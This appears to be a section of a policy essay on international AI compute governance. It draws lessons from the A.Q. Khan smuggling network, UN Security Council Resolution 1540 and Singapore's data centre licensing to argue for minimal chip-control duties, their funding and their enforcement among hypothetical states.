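Dubai's officials had less of an excuse. In *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (The New York Times, 2004), the arms-control campaigners Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz quote Dubai's customs agency promising traders that goods could pass through "without any hassles". In 2003, despite American protests, Emirati customs let through 66 high-speed switches bound for a businessman in Pakistan and suitable for detonating nuclear weapons. Milhollin and Motz complain that the United States did not hint at a penalty, even though it had troops in the Emirates and was about to deliver 80 fighter jets.

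Khan's suppliers made parts in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai to hide their destination, though neither government was trying to build a bomb. A smuggler could likewise use Belmar even if its government had no interest in frontier AI.

### What resolution 1540 demanded

In September 2003, less than two weeks before the seizure at Taranto, President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to require every state to outlaw such trade. The Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* the following April, under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must also secure related materials and control their export, transit and re-export, with checks on end users and penalties for violations. These duties apply even to states with no nuclear industry.

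Many governments disliked how the Council did this. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes objections that 15 states were making law for everyone, and that the text might legitimise some states' weapons. One draft referred to "illicit acquisition" of weapons, which implied that some acquisition could be lawful. The drafters removed the phrase and added references to disarmament. They also dropped a call to "interdict" shipments, after which China agreed. Datan finds that the final text met many concerns but some distrust remained, perhaps more about the process than the result.

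### Nearly full reporting, slow laws

States were supposed to submit a first report within six months. By March 2026, 185 of the 193 UN members had done so, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, counted 157 with a national contact point. The 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution, found in its 2022 review that states had made significant progress, but in November 2025 its chair still called full implementation "a long-term task".

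These figures mostly measure paperwork, and a government can file a report without training any customs officers. The two countries at the centre of the Khan affair took years to pass the laws the resolution required. The United Arab Emirates had no export control law until 2007, according to the law professor Bashar Malkawi, who describes its gap between commitment and compliance as the widest of any country. Malaysia did not pass its law until 2010.

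NTI, an American group that works on nuclear threats, reports that traffickers used Malaysian ports noticeably more after Dubai tightened its controls under foreign pressure. This is the clearest case in this history of illicit trade moving from one lightly regulated state to another. It suggests that chip controls should start everywhere on the same day, since smugglers would otherwise move to states where the controls had not yet started.

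Malaysia's trade ministry, in *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, presents the 2010 law as a response to the resolution. But the timing was partly due to embarrassment. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia finally adopts national export controls* notes that the law came just before a summit on nuclear security. Six years of a binding duty had not been enough to make Malaysia pass the law, perhaps because the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. The law still proved useful in 2025, when Malaysia relied on it to introduce its permit for AI chips.

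The Khan case is mainly relevant to chip diversion. Chips should be easier to control than centrifuge parts, because few companies make them and an engineer can recognise an Nvidia server, whereas aluminium tubes have many uses. The resolution's record offers no guidance on remote access, because nobody could rent a centrifuge over a network. Libya also wanted a weapon it could not lawfully buy, which is a much stronger motive than a developer's wish to avoid a test.

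The Security Council is also unlikely to impose AI duties. The United States and China could each veto a resolution, and the United States has told the Council that it opposes global governance of AI. A treaty would take longer, but its members would at least have agreed to the list of duties.

### Singapore's licences

Singapore is already setting up part of the regulatory system that minimal duties would need. Its parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026 with the support of all its members (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Large operators will need licences by mid-2027, Singapore Law Watch reports.

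MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) describes the two kinds of licence that the law creates. One is mainly about energy efficiency, and every data centre with at least 3 megawatts for its computers needs it. The other requires security measures, recovery plans and reports of serious incidents, and is for large cloud companies and for data centres with at least 10 megawatts that serve outside customers. At Nusajaya's ratio of chips to power, the two levels correspond to about 3,600 and 12,000 H100s, so the higher one is close to the suggested threshold for registering AI clusters.

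Neither licence was designed to find training runs. The 10-megawatt licence does not cover a data centre that a company uses only for itself, and a developer moving its training to Singapore might build one. The operator of a shared building is also not responsible for its customers' equipment. The government could add a question about AI chips to the 3-megawatt licence, which has no exemption for private use, and extend it to tenants.

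Requiring data centres to report changes in ownership could help against shell companies. In MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), some businesses objected to reporting changes as small as 5%. The ministry kept the threshold to learn more about who owned data centres, but promised simpler paperwork where control does not change.

Some members of Singapore's parliament worried that the law would send investment to neighbouring countries. Malaysia offers data centres tax allowances worth 60 to 100% of qualifying capital spending, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore and Malaysia approach data centre development with different strategies*. Only companies that want the allowance have to meet Malaysia's efficiency requirements. The law firm expects Singapore's rules to raise costs, but thinks investors will like their stability. It is too early for data on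 which effect is larger. The politicians would have less reason to worry if every country in the region had the same minimal duties, which is a good argument for a common list.

### Cheap for Belmar, less so for its neighbours

The duties would cost a state with large data centres very little relative to the size of its industry. Belmar's 1.4 gigawatts would cost about $53 billion to build at Nusajaya's price per megawatt. An office of 20 inspectors and clerks might cost $2 million a year. Operators would have some extra work, but they already keep billing records and must know how many chips they own.

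The duties are harder to justify for a poor country with no data centres. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, favour a binding treaty with tiered obligations, partly to stop companies from moving to places with weak safeguards. They also point out that many states in the Global South lack the capacity to regulate AI and have had little say in rules made elsewhere. Such a state could reasonably object to having its few trained officials spend time on chip controls when it imports no chips.

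A one-page declaration each year would be enough for most of the duties. Chip controls need more care because a country can become a hub for trade in goods it has no industry to use, as Dubai did for centrifuge parts without having an enrichment plant. But the inspectorate could use chip suppliers' sales and delivery records to see which countries the trade passes through, and require a full permit system only from those countries. A country that suddenly ordered thousands of servers would then have to set up a permit system before the next delivery.

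Another objection is that minimal duties would legitimise an unequal order. Belmar's officials would be policing chips under a system in which Arden's developers train the most powerful models, and Arden would have passed the threshold before it was set. The inequality would be smaller if Arden accepted the same six duties in addition to its own and a common body issued the training licences, but it would not disappear, because building a frontier developer would still be far harder for Belmar than keeping one is for Arden. Belmar may accept this in return for chips and safer models, but its consent would mean more if it had helped to write the list of duties. Students in the laboratory cooperated better when they had negotiated the minimum themselves. The drafting of resolution 1540 began among the five permanent members, and it left some states suspicious.

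The most likely failure is that states adopt the duties but don't enforce them. The inspectorate should judge states by results instead of by the reports they file. If suppliers' records show that 100,000 H100s went to Belmar and inspectors can account for only 85,000, Belmar should have to explain where the other 15,000 are, however good its laws are. Inspectors could also pose as customers and ask Belmar's operators for enough compute to train a frontier model, to test whether the operators check customers' identities.

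### Paying for the duties and enforcing them

Resolution 1540 invites states to help others on request if they can, but it creates no fund. An AI agreement could create one with a small levy on compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A levy of $1 a year on each would raise $22 million, or about $230,000 for each of the 95 exempt states, which could pay for a small registry in most of them. H100s cost around $30,000 each, so owners would barely notice the levy. Countries with busy ports would need more money, and some countries would need borrowed inspectors or help drafting laws more than cash. The fund should pay for staff and equipment, not for promises, to avoid repeating the problem with HFC-23 credits.

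Expelling a state for ignoring its duties would be a poor punishment, because it would also release the state from those duties. Belmar would lose its vote, but like Corvia, it would no longer be bound by its promises. Milder penalties would keep Belmar as a member. Under the UN Charter, a country that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Belmar could similarly lose its vote on testing standards until it opened its register to inspectors.

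A public warning can also be costly. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, lists countries that need closer monitoring, and banks tend to treat business there as riskier. The United Arab Emirates was listed in March 2022 and removed in February 2024 after tightening its controls. Lenders to data centres might react similarly, judging by how quickly they held back in Malaysia in November 2026.

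If a warning did not work, the members could require inspections before each large chip delivery, then stop deliveries to the operators at fault, and only then to the whole country. Targeting operators first would spare Belmar's hospitals and banks, and give honest data centre operators a reason to press the government to act. The members should publish the condition for ending each step. None of these steps would switch off chips that Belmar already had, so the inspectorate would have to issue the warning when chips first went missing rather than wait for proof of an untested run.
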